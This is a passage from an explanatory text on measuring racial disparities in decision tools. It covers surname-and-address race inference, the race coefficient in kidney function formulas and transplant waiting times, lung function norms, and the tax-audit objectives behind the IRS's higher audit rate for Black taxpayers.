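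These objections are strongest when a company wants everyone's data and has no plan to act on what it finds, and weaker when an independent body asks a sample of people, runs one test and deletes the answers. Andrus and Villeneuve see promise in third parties that hold the data, and in encryption that lets a company learn group totals but no individual's answer. They also propose data trusts and cooperatives, which would give people a say in the categories and in how their data is used. Companies have little reason to work with such bodies without legal pressure. Andrus and Villeneuve also argue that for some systems, the greater harm may come from using the system at all, which better group data would not fix.

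### Inferring race from a name and an address

Many auditors infer people's race because the law often forbids asking about it but not inferring it. Inferring race still raises a privacy problem, because people may not know that somebody has assigned them a race and cannot correct it.

The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study health disparities. It combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

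P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / sum over all groups *k* of [P(*k* | *s*) × P(*g* | *k*)]

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of group *r* that lives in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and an area is home to 1 in 10,000 members of A and 4 in 10,000 members of B. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so a resident with that surname has a 73% chance of belonging to B (1.6 / 2.2).

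The formula assumes that surname and area are independent within each group, so P(*g* | *r*, *s*) = P(*g* | *r*). Xin and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The US consumer finance regulator nevertheless used the method in a case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013. Critics disputed whether inferred race could support such a penalty.

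Auditors often turn the probabilities into labels by giving each person the likeliest group. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of A and 20% of B. Of the people labeled B, 70% truly belong to B, and of those labeled A, 95% truly belong to A. If labeling errors are unrelated to refusal within each true group, then

refusal rate for label B = 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 10% = 17%

refusal rate for label A = 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%

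The auditor will find a gap of 6.5 points instead of 10. In general, such errors multiply the true gap by the sum of the two accuracy rates minus one, which here is 0.70 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.65.

However, the errors are often related to refusal, because an address can affect both the inferred race and the lender's decision. The table divides 5,000 applicants by label and true group. The true refusal rates are 10% and 20% in both scenarios.

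| | Applicants | Refused, errors unrelated | Refused, errors related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label B, truly B | 700 | 140 | 154 |
| Label B, truly A | 300 | 30 | 60 |
| Label A, truly A | 3,800 | 380 | 350 |
| Label A, truly B | 200 | 40 | 26 |
| Refusal rate, label B | | 17.0% | 21.4% |
| Refusal rate, label A | | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Measured gap | | 6.5 points | 12.0 points |

In the second scenario, members of A who live in mostly B neighborhoods are poorer than other members of A, and the lender refuses them more often. The program mislabels them as B and mislabels better-off members of B in mostly A neighborhoods as A, and both errors widen the measured gap.

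### Insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues found both effects in North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. They linked about 1.85 million voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex, and inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. The inferred race matched the reported race for 86% of voters labeled white and 74% of those labeled Black. About a third of voters who reported being Black were labeled white.

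The table gives the average monthly premium of each group compared with that of white voters. The middle column shows what the researchers would expect if the labels only mixed the groups together.

| | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +$2.04 | +$1.68 | +$1.77 |
| Black | +$2.66 | +$1.71 | +$3.42 |
| Hispanic | +$3.55 | +$2.52 | +$3.32 |

Mixing the groups shrinks every gap because many of the mislabeled people are white, and white voters had the lowest premiums. But when the researchers used inferred race with the actual premiums, the gap for Black voters grew by 29%. The program made larger errors in ZIP codes whose racial makeup was unusual for the state, and these errors correlated with differences in premiums that race did not explain. The gap was still too large after adjustments for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27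 instead of $1.74).

The premiums are for a standard driver with a clean record, so they can differ only by ZIP code, age and sex. This probably makes the link between address and price stronger than in an insurer's own data, where driving records also affect the price. The error may be a different size in a real audit, but an auditor cannot assume that inferred race gives a conservative estimate.

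### Labels or weights

Chen and colleagues explain when inferred group labels exaggerate a gap in approval rates. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighborhood's majority group will find a gap of 100 points.

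They propose weighting each person by the probabilities instead, so that a resident of the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. In this example, weighting gives a gap of exactly 40 points. It works whenever people with the same name and address data have the same approval rate in both groups. But if the lender treats members of B worse than their neighbors in A, weighting counts some of those neighbors' approvals toward B and understates the gap. This is a serious weakness, because unequal treatment of otherwise similar people is often what an auditor wants to find.

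If the lender favors B over its neighbors, weighting overstates the gap. In Chen and colleagues' second example, the true gap is 10 points, but labels give an estimate of 46 points and weights would give about 18.

They also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included self-reported race. When race was inferred from addresses alone, labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Auditors can require a higher probability before assigning a label, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of people without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overestimate worse.

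### How far apart the bounds are

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that even unlimited data of this kind generally cannot determine the true gap unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision, or the auditor adds strong assumptions, such as the one that makes weighting work. Otherwise, the auditor can still calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data.

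Suppose a neighborhood has *n* applicants, of whom *b* belong to B, and the lender refuses *r* of them. Then

max(0, *b* + *r* − *n*) ≤ refused applicants from B ≤ min(*b*, *r*)

If 98 of 100 applicants in a neighborhood belong to B and the lender refuses 20, at least 18 of those refused are from B, because only two applicants are from A. Adding up these limits across all neighborhoods gives limits for the whole population.

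The table applies this to two neighborhoods with 100 applicants each. The lender refuses 20 people in the mostly B neighborhood and 10 in the mostly A one.

| Share of local majority | Refusal rate, B | Refusal rate, A | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% to 22% | 8% to 12% | 6 to 14 points |
| 95% | 15% to 25% | 5% to 15% | 0 to 20 points |
| 70% | 0% to 30% | 0% to 30% | −30 to 30 points |

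Bounds are too wide to use when they include both zero and gaps large enough to matter, because the auditor cannot tell whether there is a problem or which group it affects. Wide bounds can still establish that a gap exists if they stay well away from zero. In Kallus and colleagues' mortgage study, predicting race from location and income gave wide bounds. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow bounds. Other researchers have applied such bounds to US tax audits.

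Even narrow bounds can be wrong if the census figures don't match the applicants. If 30% of a neighborhood's residents belong to B but only 10% of its loan applicants do, the calculation uses the wrong percentage, and the true gap may lie outside the bounds.

When the bounds are too wide, a sample of self-reports is usually more informative than a better formula. With answers from 1,000 applicants in each group, an auditor could measure a gap of 10 points to within about 3 points. This assumes that the people who answer are similar to those who don't, but people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

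## Turning research findings into formulas and guidelines

Some medical formulas have used a patient's race to calculate a result. Researchers usually started with a study that found an average difference between racial groups, then turned that difference into a coefficient, a number that raises or lowers the result for everyone in a group. A professional society then recommended the formula in a guideline, laboratories built it into their software, and an agency set the cut-off for receiving treatment or money. People at each step could use the coefficient without knowing where it came from.

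### The origin of the kidney coefficient

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly takes an infusion and timed samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high creatinine level suggests weak kidneys, but it can also come from large muscles, a high-protein diet or certain drugs.

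*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the formulas that researchers built to estimate kidney function. One from 1976 used data from 249 men in Canada. Because the sample included no women, the formula adjusts for them with a figure based on earlier work, multiplying the result by 0.85. Doctors still use this formula in cancer treatment.

Race entered the calculation in 1999. The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study was a trial of whether eating less protein and controlling blood pressure strictly would slow kidney disease. Its researchers also used the data to build a better formula. Of the 1,628 patients, 12% were Black. Study staff had assigned each patient's race, probably by looking at skin color, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white. Among patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex,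 Black patients had a higher measured GFR on average. In a version updated in 2006, with creatinine in milligrams per deciliter,

estimated GFR = 175 × creatinine<sup>−1.154</sup> × age<sup>−0.203</sup> × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

The researchers cited earlier studies as evidence that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. The formula had no input for muscle or diet, so it could not separate their effects from those of anything else that differed between the groups. The size of a group coefficient also depends on what else the formula includes. For example, a version with two more blood measurements had a coefficient of 1.18.

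In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate formula based on 8,254 people from ten studies. It multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. Many of the Black participants came from a trial of people with high blood pressure but not diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease. Nearly half of that trial's participants had incomes below $15,000 a year.

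Both formulas performed poorly in several African countries. The Black coefficient also substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If the coefficient described a biological trait common to Black people, it should have worked in those places too.

### What got lost on the way

| Step | What people did | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|
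| From study to coefficient | Researchers reduced a difference between trial patients to one number | The cause, which nobody had established |
| From coefficient to laboratory report | Laboratories printed one estimate for Black patients and another for everyone else | The sample, and how its members got their race labels |
| From report to guideline | Doctors used the estimate to diagnose and stage kidney disease | The uncertainty of each estimate |
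| From guideline to eligibility rule | The transplant system set a limit of 20 for starting the wait | The purpose, which was to estimate kidney function across a wide range |

Before 2021, laboratory reports typically showed two race-based GFR estimates, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). A doctor with a patient of mixed ancestry had to pick one without guidance from the formula.

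The 2009 formula's estimates were highly uncertain, with about 84% falling within 30% of the measured GFR. For a patient whose true GFR is 20, that means a result between 14 and 26, and about one patient in six would have a larger error. The 16% coefficient was smaller than this 30% margin, but it raised every Black patient's estimate, whereas ordinary errors make some patients eligible too early and others too late.

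### Missing a limit of 20

In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated GFR falls to 20. Suppose the 2009 formula gives a woman an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. If her record lists her as white, she qualifies. If it lists her as Black, her estimate is

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

and she does not. Her unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If she loses 1.5 points a year, a Black patient reaches the limit 1.8 years later than a white patient with the same blood test.

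The delay in real patients was similar. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick and colleagues studied 1,658 Black people with chronic kidney disease. Without the coefficient, the median time at which their estimated rate fell below 20 came 1.9 years earlier. A delay matters even to patients who eventually join the transplant waiting list, because candidates gain priority the longer they wait.

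### The 2021 equation

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating GFR. It recommended that all laboratories immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI formula that leaves out race. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein that the kidneys filter and whose level depends less on muscle and diet.

The new formula did more than delete the old coefficient. Deletion alone would have lowered Black patients' estimates by 14% and left everyone else's unchanged. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deletion would have raised the share of Black adults in the range for chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people.

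Researchers who fit a formula without race get a compromise between the groups instead. If 32% of the people in the data are Black, as in the sample used to develop the 2009 formula, and race is unrelated to the other inputs, the compromise multiplies everyone's unadjusted estimate by roughly

1.159<sup>0.32</sup> = 1.05

An estimate of 18 becomes about 18.9 for any patient, so the Black woman in the example now qualifies. But a white patient with an estimate of 19.5, who used to qualify, now gets 20.4 and no longer does. With more Black patients in the data, the compromise would have been higher for everyone.

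This calculation is approximate, but the real formula errs in the expected directions. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the formula slightly overestimates function in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that 5.51 million adults who are not Black would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories instead kept the 2009 formula, without a separate value for Black patients.

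### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function on July 27, 2022. The ban did not help people whom the old formula had already delayed, so from January 5, 2023, the network gave kidney programs a year to review their entire waiting lists and request corrections (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). To correct a Black candidate's waiting time, a program must document that the candidate's estimate was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it, according to the national registry of transplant recipients (SRTR, 2024). The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that estimate.

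A study of 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black, found that 21,119 had received a correction. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. HCPLive reports that the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

Extra waiting time changes the order of a queue without adding any kidneys, so it is surprising that nobody else seemed to lose out. Rohan Khazanchi, one of the researchers, told STAT that this may be because more kidneys became available in those years (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). If so, other candidates might have received even more transplants without the policy, and comparing rates before and after it cannot rule that out.

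After the initial rise, the transplant rate among Black candidates fell by about 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, a kidney specialist attributes the leveling off to the policy being a one-time restoration of waiting time. But the rate fell equally fast among other candidates, so something that affected everyone probably contributed.

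The correction also missed many people it was meant for. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center. Only 109 had received extra time, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who had seen a doctor regularly before their kidneys failed were more likely to have old test results. Patients first diagnosed in an emergency room had none, even if poor access to care had caused the late diagnosis. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that transplant centers varied in how consistently they used the corrections.

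The remedy also depends on recorded race. Programs do not assess candidates for a correction if they are listed as white on the waiting list, even if a laboratory once used the Black value for them. In June 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee asked its board to require a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race. It also wanted programs to tell every candidate whether they had found supporting records and submitted a request.

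### Lung function, where the norm is in dispute

Kidney researchers can check a formula against measured GFR. Lung function is a harder case because the measurement is not in dispute. A patient blows into a spirometer, which records the volume of air, and the laboratory compares it with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years laboratories also matched patients by race, using lower expected volumes for Black people.

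In 2023 the American Thoracic Society advised against race-specific equations and recommended GLI Global, an equation from the Global Lung Function Initiative. This "race-neutral" equation does not require the patient's race as an input, but *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that it is a weighted average of the earlier race-specific ones.

An invented example shows who is affected. Two men have the same age and height, and the laboratory treats anything below 80% of the expected volume as impaired. (Many laboratories use a statistical lower limit instead.)

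| | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volume | 2.9 liters | 3.1 liters |
| Expected, by race | 3.4 liters | 4.0 liters |
| Result | 85%, normal | 78%, impaired |
| Expected, combined | 3.7 liters | 3.7 liters |
| Result | 78%, impaired | 84%, normal |

The new equation reverses both diagnoses, although neither man's lungs have changed. Which result is right depends on why healthy Black volunteers had lower lung volumes in the original studies. If the cause was polluted air or poverty in childhood, a race-specific norm treats damage as normal, but a shared norm will label some healthy people as ill if part of the cause was inherited body build. Ancestry and environment both affect lung function, and researchers cannot tell from the reference data how much each contributed.

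*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients over time. Black patients whom the race-neutral equation moved from normal to abnormal had a similar trajectory to Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. White patients whom it moved from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal under both. This is good evidence for the race-neutral equation because the patients' later lung function does not depend on either equation's definition of normal. However, the study covers a single center and does not show that the new diagnoses lead to better treatment.

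*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the change to race-neutral equations raised the number of Black people with restriction, a pattern that suggests reduced lung volume, by nearly 40%. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a study at a hospital for patients with few other options, normal results became less common among Black patients and more common among white and Hispanic patients.

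In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated the US effects of replacing race-adjusted equations with race-neutral ones. The switch could change the diagnosis of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people and eligibility for certain jobs for about 2.3 million. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

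The new equation can harm Black people as well as White veterans. A lower result helps a Black worker who claims compensation for damaged lungs, but it can disqualify the same worker from a job as a firefighter. It can also lead a surgeon to decide that an operation on a lung tumor is too risky. An agency that adopts the new equation may therefore need to reconsider the cut-offs it chose when the old equations were in use.

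### Test norms in the football settlement

Race-based expected scores also affected compensation for retired players in the US National Football League. Under a settlement over brain injuries, players could claim for dementia if they scored far enough below an expected level on tests of memory and thinking. Examiners could adjust that level by race, using published norms with lower expected scores for Black people.

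Suppose the expected score is 50 for a white player and 45 for a Black player of the same age and education, and a player must score at least 15 points below his expected score to be paid. If both score 33, the white player is 17 points below his expected score and gets paid, while the Black player is 12 points below his and gets nothing.

Such norms have a defensible use in a clinic, where they can keep a doctor from diagnosing brain damage in a healthy person who went to a poor school. In the settlement, the same adjustment made it harder for Black players to prove an injury. The examiners needed to know how far each man had declined, and a racial average is a crude substitute for his own earlier level. A test from the start of his career would have been much better evidence.

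Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over the practice in 2020. In March 2022 a federal judge approved a change that removed race from the scoring and let players have earlier tests rescored.

### Keeping, removing or replacing the term

The main argument for keeping a race term is accuracy. Williams points out that the old kidney formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. Coots and colleagues add that a formula that underestimates Black patients' kidney function can lead to unnecessary treatment. They argue that if policymakers want more Black patients to receive transplants, it would be better to decide that openly than to use a less accurate estimate. Low estimates can also keep patients from getting drugs such as metformin, a diabetes treatment, or lead doctors to give too little chemotherapy.

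But a formula that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate near a cut-off. Zelnick and colleagues found that the race term made estimates too high at low levels of kidney function, close to the transplant limit of 20. An earlier study of the same patients had favored keeping the term, based on its accuracy across the whole range, but accuracy near the limit matters more for transplant decisions.

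A recent English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, gives some support to both sides. Among adults with moderate kidney disease, the 2021 creatinine formula was less accurate for Black people than for white people. But removing the Black factor from the older CKD-EPI formula did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black people.

A race term can also turn the way patients were treated in the past into advice for new patients, which is another reason to remove it. Doctors used a calculator to estimate the chance that a woman who had had a cesarean section could later give birth vaginally. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances because women in those groups had succeeded less often in the past. Income, access to care and other unmeasured factors may have caused that difference, but doctors could use the estimate to discourage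 a woman from trying. The calculator's developers later produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, although they did not report its accuracy for each group.

Removing race may also do little harm. Coots and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race and found that 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both. Those whose recommendation changed were mostly near the threshold, where screening brings little net benefit either way. By the researchers' simplified measure of costs and benefits, including race improved the overall result by only 0.2%. Kidney transplants are scarce and can save lives, so a small change in an estimate can matter much more for them.

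The best option, where it exists, is to replace race with a measurement of whatever it stood in for. Researchers who developed a formula based on cystatin C alone left out a Black coefficient because it did not improve the formula. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of formulas that combine cystatin C with creatinine. The average error was −1.8 points for both Black participants and others, although the figure for Black participants was less certain (confidence interval −6.1 to 2.6). The English study also found no evidence that the accuracy of formulas with cystatin C differed between ethnic groups. For a patient close to a transplant limit, adding a cystatin C test is therefore better supported than either way of handling race in a creatinine formula.

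Other replacements are less direct. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease, leave out race and can use an index of deprivation in the patient's ZIP code. Switching to them would make about 17 million fewer US adults eligible for drugs to lower cholesterol or blood pressure, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than white adults. This may be an improvement, since the previous equations overestimated risk in every racial group, but the number of people who lose eligibility doesn't show whether the treatment would have helped them.

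KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported in November that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. Oza says dozens of tools still use race. Khazanchi is now campaigning for a remedy for workers whose compensation depended on race-based lung tests.

### Questions to ask before a finding becomes a rule

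A reviewer who receives a proposed coefficient, norm or cut-off should ask:

- **Who was in the study?** How many came from the group in question, who assigned them to it, and does the category mean the same thing where the rule will apply?
- **What could have caused the difference?** Did the researchers measure any of the likely causes, and how much does the coefficient change when the formula includes them?
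- **How large are the errors near the cut-off?** Figures for the whole range are not enough, and the reviewer needs them separately for each group.
- **What was the finding for?** A norm that prevents false alarms in a clinic may block valid claims in a compensation scheme.
- **Who changes sides?** The developer should run the old and new versions on the same people and count those who gain or lose eligibility, separately for each use of the result.
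- **Is there a more direct measurement?** Its price should be compared with the cost of the wrong decisions it would prevent, and an agency can reserve it for people near the cut-off.
- **What do the people affected know that the data leave out?** Were and colleagues recommend consulting them before anyone builds the model, when its purpose can still change.
- **Could the agency undo the rule?** It should keep the original measurements and the version of the formula behind each decision, so that people do not have to find a laboratory report from ten years ago to prove that the rule harmed them.

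## Turning a score into a decision rule

A score of 30% is an estimate of how likely something is, and an agency still has to decide how to act on it. Someone has to choose an objective (which cases are worth finding), a threshold (how high a score must be), the number of places, and the action that follows. Each choice can widen or narrow a disparity even if the scores stay the same.

Suppose a program scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and its scores are calibrated.

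| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 100 |
| 30% | 250 | 300 |
| 10% | 700 | 600 |

An agency that acts on scores above 50% will select 5% of A and 10% of B. If it lowers the threshold to 20%, it will select 30% of A and 40% of B. People in B are twice as likely as people in A to be selected under the first rule and only a third more likely under the second, although the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 10. Often nobody chooses the threshold directly, and it depends on how many cases the staff can handle. An agency with enough staff for 150 cases will act only on scores above 50%, while one with enough for 700 will act on all scores above 20%.

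Whether the gap hurts group A or group B depends on the action taken. In Allegheny County, for example, one program offered families help, while the other could lead to an investigation.

### Whom the IRS audits

The best evidence on the choice of objective comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Many of its audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 the credit was worth up to $6,143 for a taxpayer with three or more children. To qualify, a child must be related to the taxpayer and live with them for more than half the year. The IRS conducts most of these audits by mail and often holds back the refund until the audit is over. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally refuses the credit.

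*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits of them. It also uses nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked almost every line. The random audits show what the IRS would have found among people it had no reason to suspect.

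The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used the version of BISG that includes first names to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. The bounds proposed by Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show even which group the IRS audited more. Elzayn's team therefore used two estimates that they expected to err in opposite directions.

The first weights each taxpayer by the probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and reads off the values at 0% and 100%. If the IRS audits 0.5% of people with a 10% probability of being Black and 1.2% of people with a 60% probability, for example, the line gives a gap of 1.4 points. Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audits a taxpayer, *B* be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and *b* be the estimated probability. With accurate probabilities and a large sample,

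weighted estimate = true gap − average Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*) / Var(*B*)

line estimate = true gap + average Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*) / Var(*b*)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter files, which include self-reported race, and found that both covariances were positive.

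The weighted estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. Together, the two estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Between 70% and 73% of the racial gap in audit rates came from unequal audit rates among EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and faced 43% of EITC audits, according to ABC News' *IRS acts to address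 wide disparity in audit rates*.

Officials were probably not singling out Black claimants. An automated program called the Dependent Database chose about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and race was not one of its inputs. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS still audited them more often than others who had underreported similar amounts.

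The IRS also blamed the audit gap on dishonest tax preparers who work in minority communities. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not verify this. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers were 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of claimants who used high-risk preparers. That difference is much too small to explain a threefold gap in audits.

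### The same claimants under another objective

The IRS designed the Dependent Database to find overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The IRS could instead have looked for the largest amounts of underreported tax from any source, including hidden income.

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate audit selection under both objectives, each time selecting 1.45% of EITC claimants, the share the IRS actually audited. For each objective, they ranked returns once by a model's predictions and once by the true amounts. No agency could know the true amounts in advance, but ranking by them shows the result of perfect prediction.

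| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underreported tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

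Looking for total underreported tax rather than overclaimed credits reverses the racial gap and finds more money, because the two objectives find different kinds of error. Each credit has a maximum, and the largest overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer had no right to claim. Hidden income has no such limit, and the claimants who underreport the most tax tend to run businesses and declare so little of their income that they seem to qualify for the EITC.

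The random audits found a wrongly claimed dependent on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues think the eligibility rules may contribute to this gap. A married stepparent can claim a partner's child, but an unmarried partner who helps support the same child generally can't, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

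Business income is also more expensive to check. An audit cost the IRS about $370 in staff time if the return reported substantial business income and about $23 if it did not. Changing the objective would raise the share of audits of such returns from 3% to 93%. The average cost of an audit would then rise from about $33 to about $345.

### Separating the policy from the model

The simulations also help separate the effect of the objective from the effect of poor predictions. If the IRS could perfectly identify total underreported tax, its audit rate for Black claimants would be 0.89 points lower than for others. If it could perfectly identify overclaimed credits, the rate for Black claimants would be 1.08 points higher than for others. Both simulations assume perfect prediction, so the 1.97-point difference between them comes from the objective alone.

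The actual gap was 1.96 points, 0.88 more than perfect detection of overclaimed credits would produce. Those 0.88 points come from the prediction model and anything else that affects selection. By this calculation, the policy accounts for a little over two-thirds of the difference between the first ranking and the real audits. That share depends on the method, because switching the objective changes the gap by 3 points when the comparison uses predictions instead of true amounts.

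The IRS keeps the details of its selection process secret, and the researchers could publish little about it. Their evidence for the process's objective comes from government documents, which describe the program as a search for ineligible credit claims, and from their own model of overclaimed credits, which produced a racial gap close to the real one.

Missing records probably explain part of the remainder. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, and information about the father was missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The agency has since filled many of these gaps with help from the Social Security Administration, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's report *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Fathers' details are still missing more often when the father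 is Black or Hispanic.

How the IRS measures success may matter too. Its main measure is the no-change rate, the share of audits that lead to no extra revenue. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, notes that the IRS counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer never replies. Suppose that, of 100 people the IRS audits, 40 don't reply, 30 made an error and 30 made none. The official no-change rate is 30%, but among people who replied it is 50%. A program that looks successful by this measure may therefore partly be selecting people who don't answer letters, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO also found that some of the program's risk scores differed by sex and had not been updated since 2001.

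### Whether tax is missing, how much, and the cost of looking

An agency that has settled on total underreported tax must still choose between predicting whether a taxpayer has underreported and predicting by how much. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses the same random audits to study how this choice affects people with different incomes. In 2014, the IRS audited people with the lowest incomes more often than any other income group except those earning nearly $1 million. But the random audits showed that underreporting becomes more common as income rises, and that the amounts are largest in the top tenth by income.

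An invented example shows how the objective can change who comes first. The audit costs are the IRS figures given above.

| | Taxpayer 1 | Taxpayer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of underreporting | 80% | 30% |
| Amount, if any | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount | $400 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | $17.39 | $16.22 |

An agency that wants to be right as often as possible will audit Taxpayer 1, and so will one that wants the best return on its spending. An agency that wants to find the most tax per audit will choose Taxpayer 2.

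Black and colleagues found the same pattern in the tax data. They first trained models to predict whether a taxpayer had underreported by more than $200. More flexible models were more accurate, but they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Standard techniques for equalizing error rates between income groups reduced the problem, but at a steep cost in revenue. When the researchers trained models to predict the amount underreported instead, audits shifted toward high-income taxpayers and found significantly more money, even without a fairness constraint.

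Taking costs into account eliminated that improvement. A program that maximized the return on each dollar the IRS spent would audit almost only people with lower incomes.

The choice between predicting "whether" and predicting "how much" seems to matter less for the racial gap among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drives the gap when both predictions target overclaimed credits.

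### Legal duties and limited budgets

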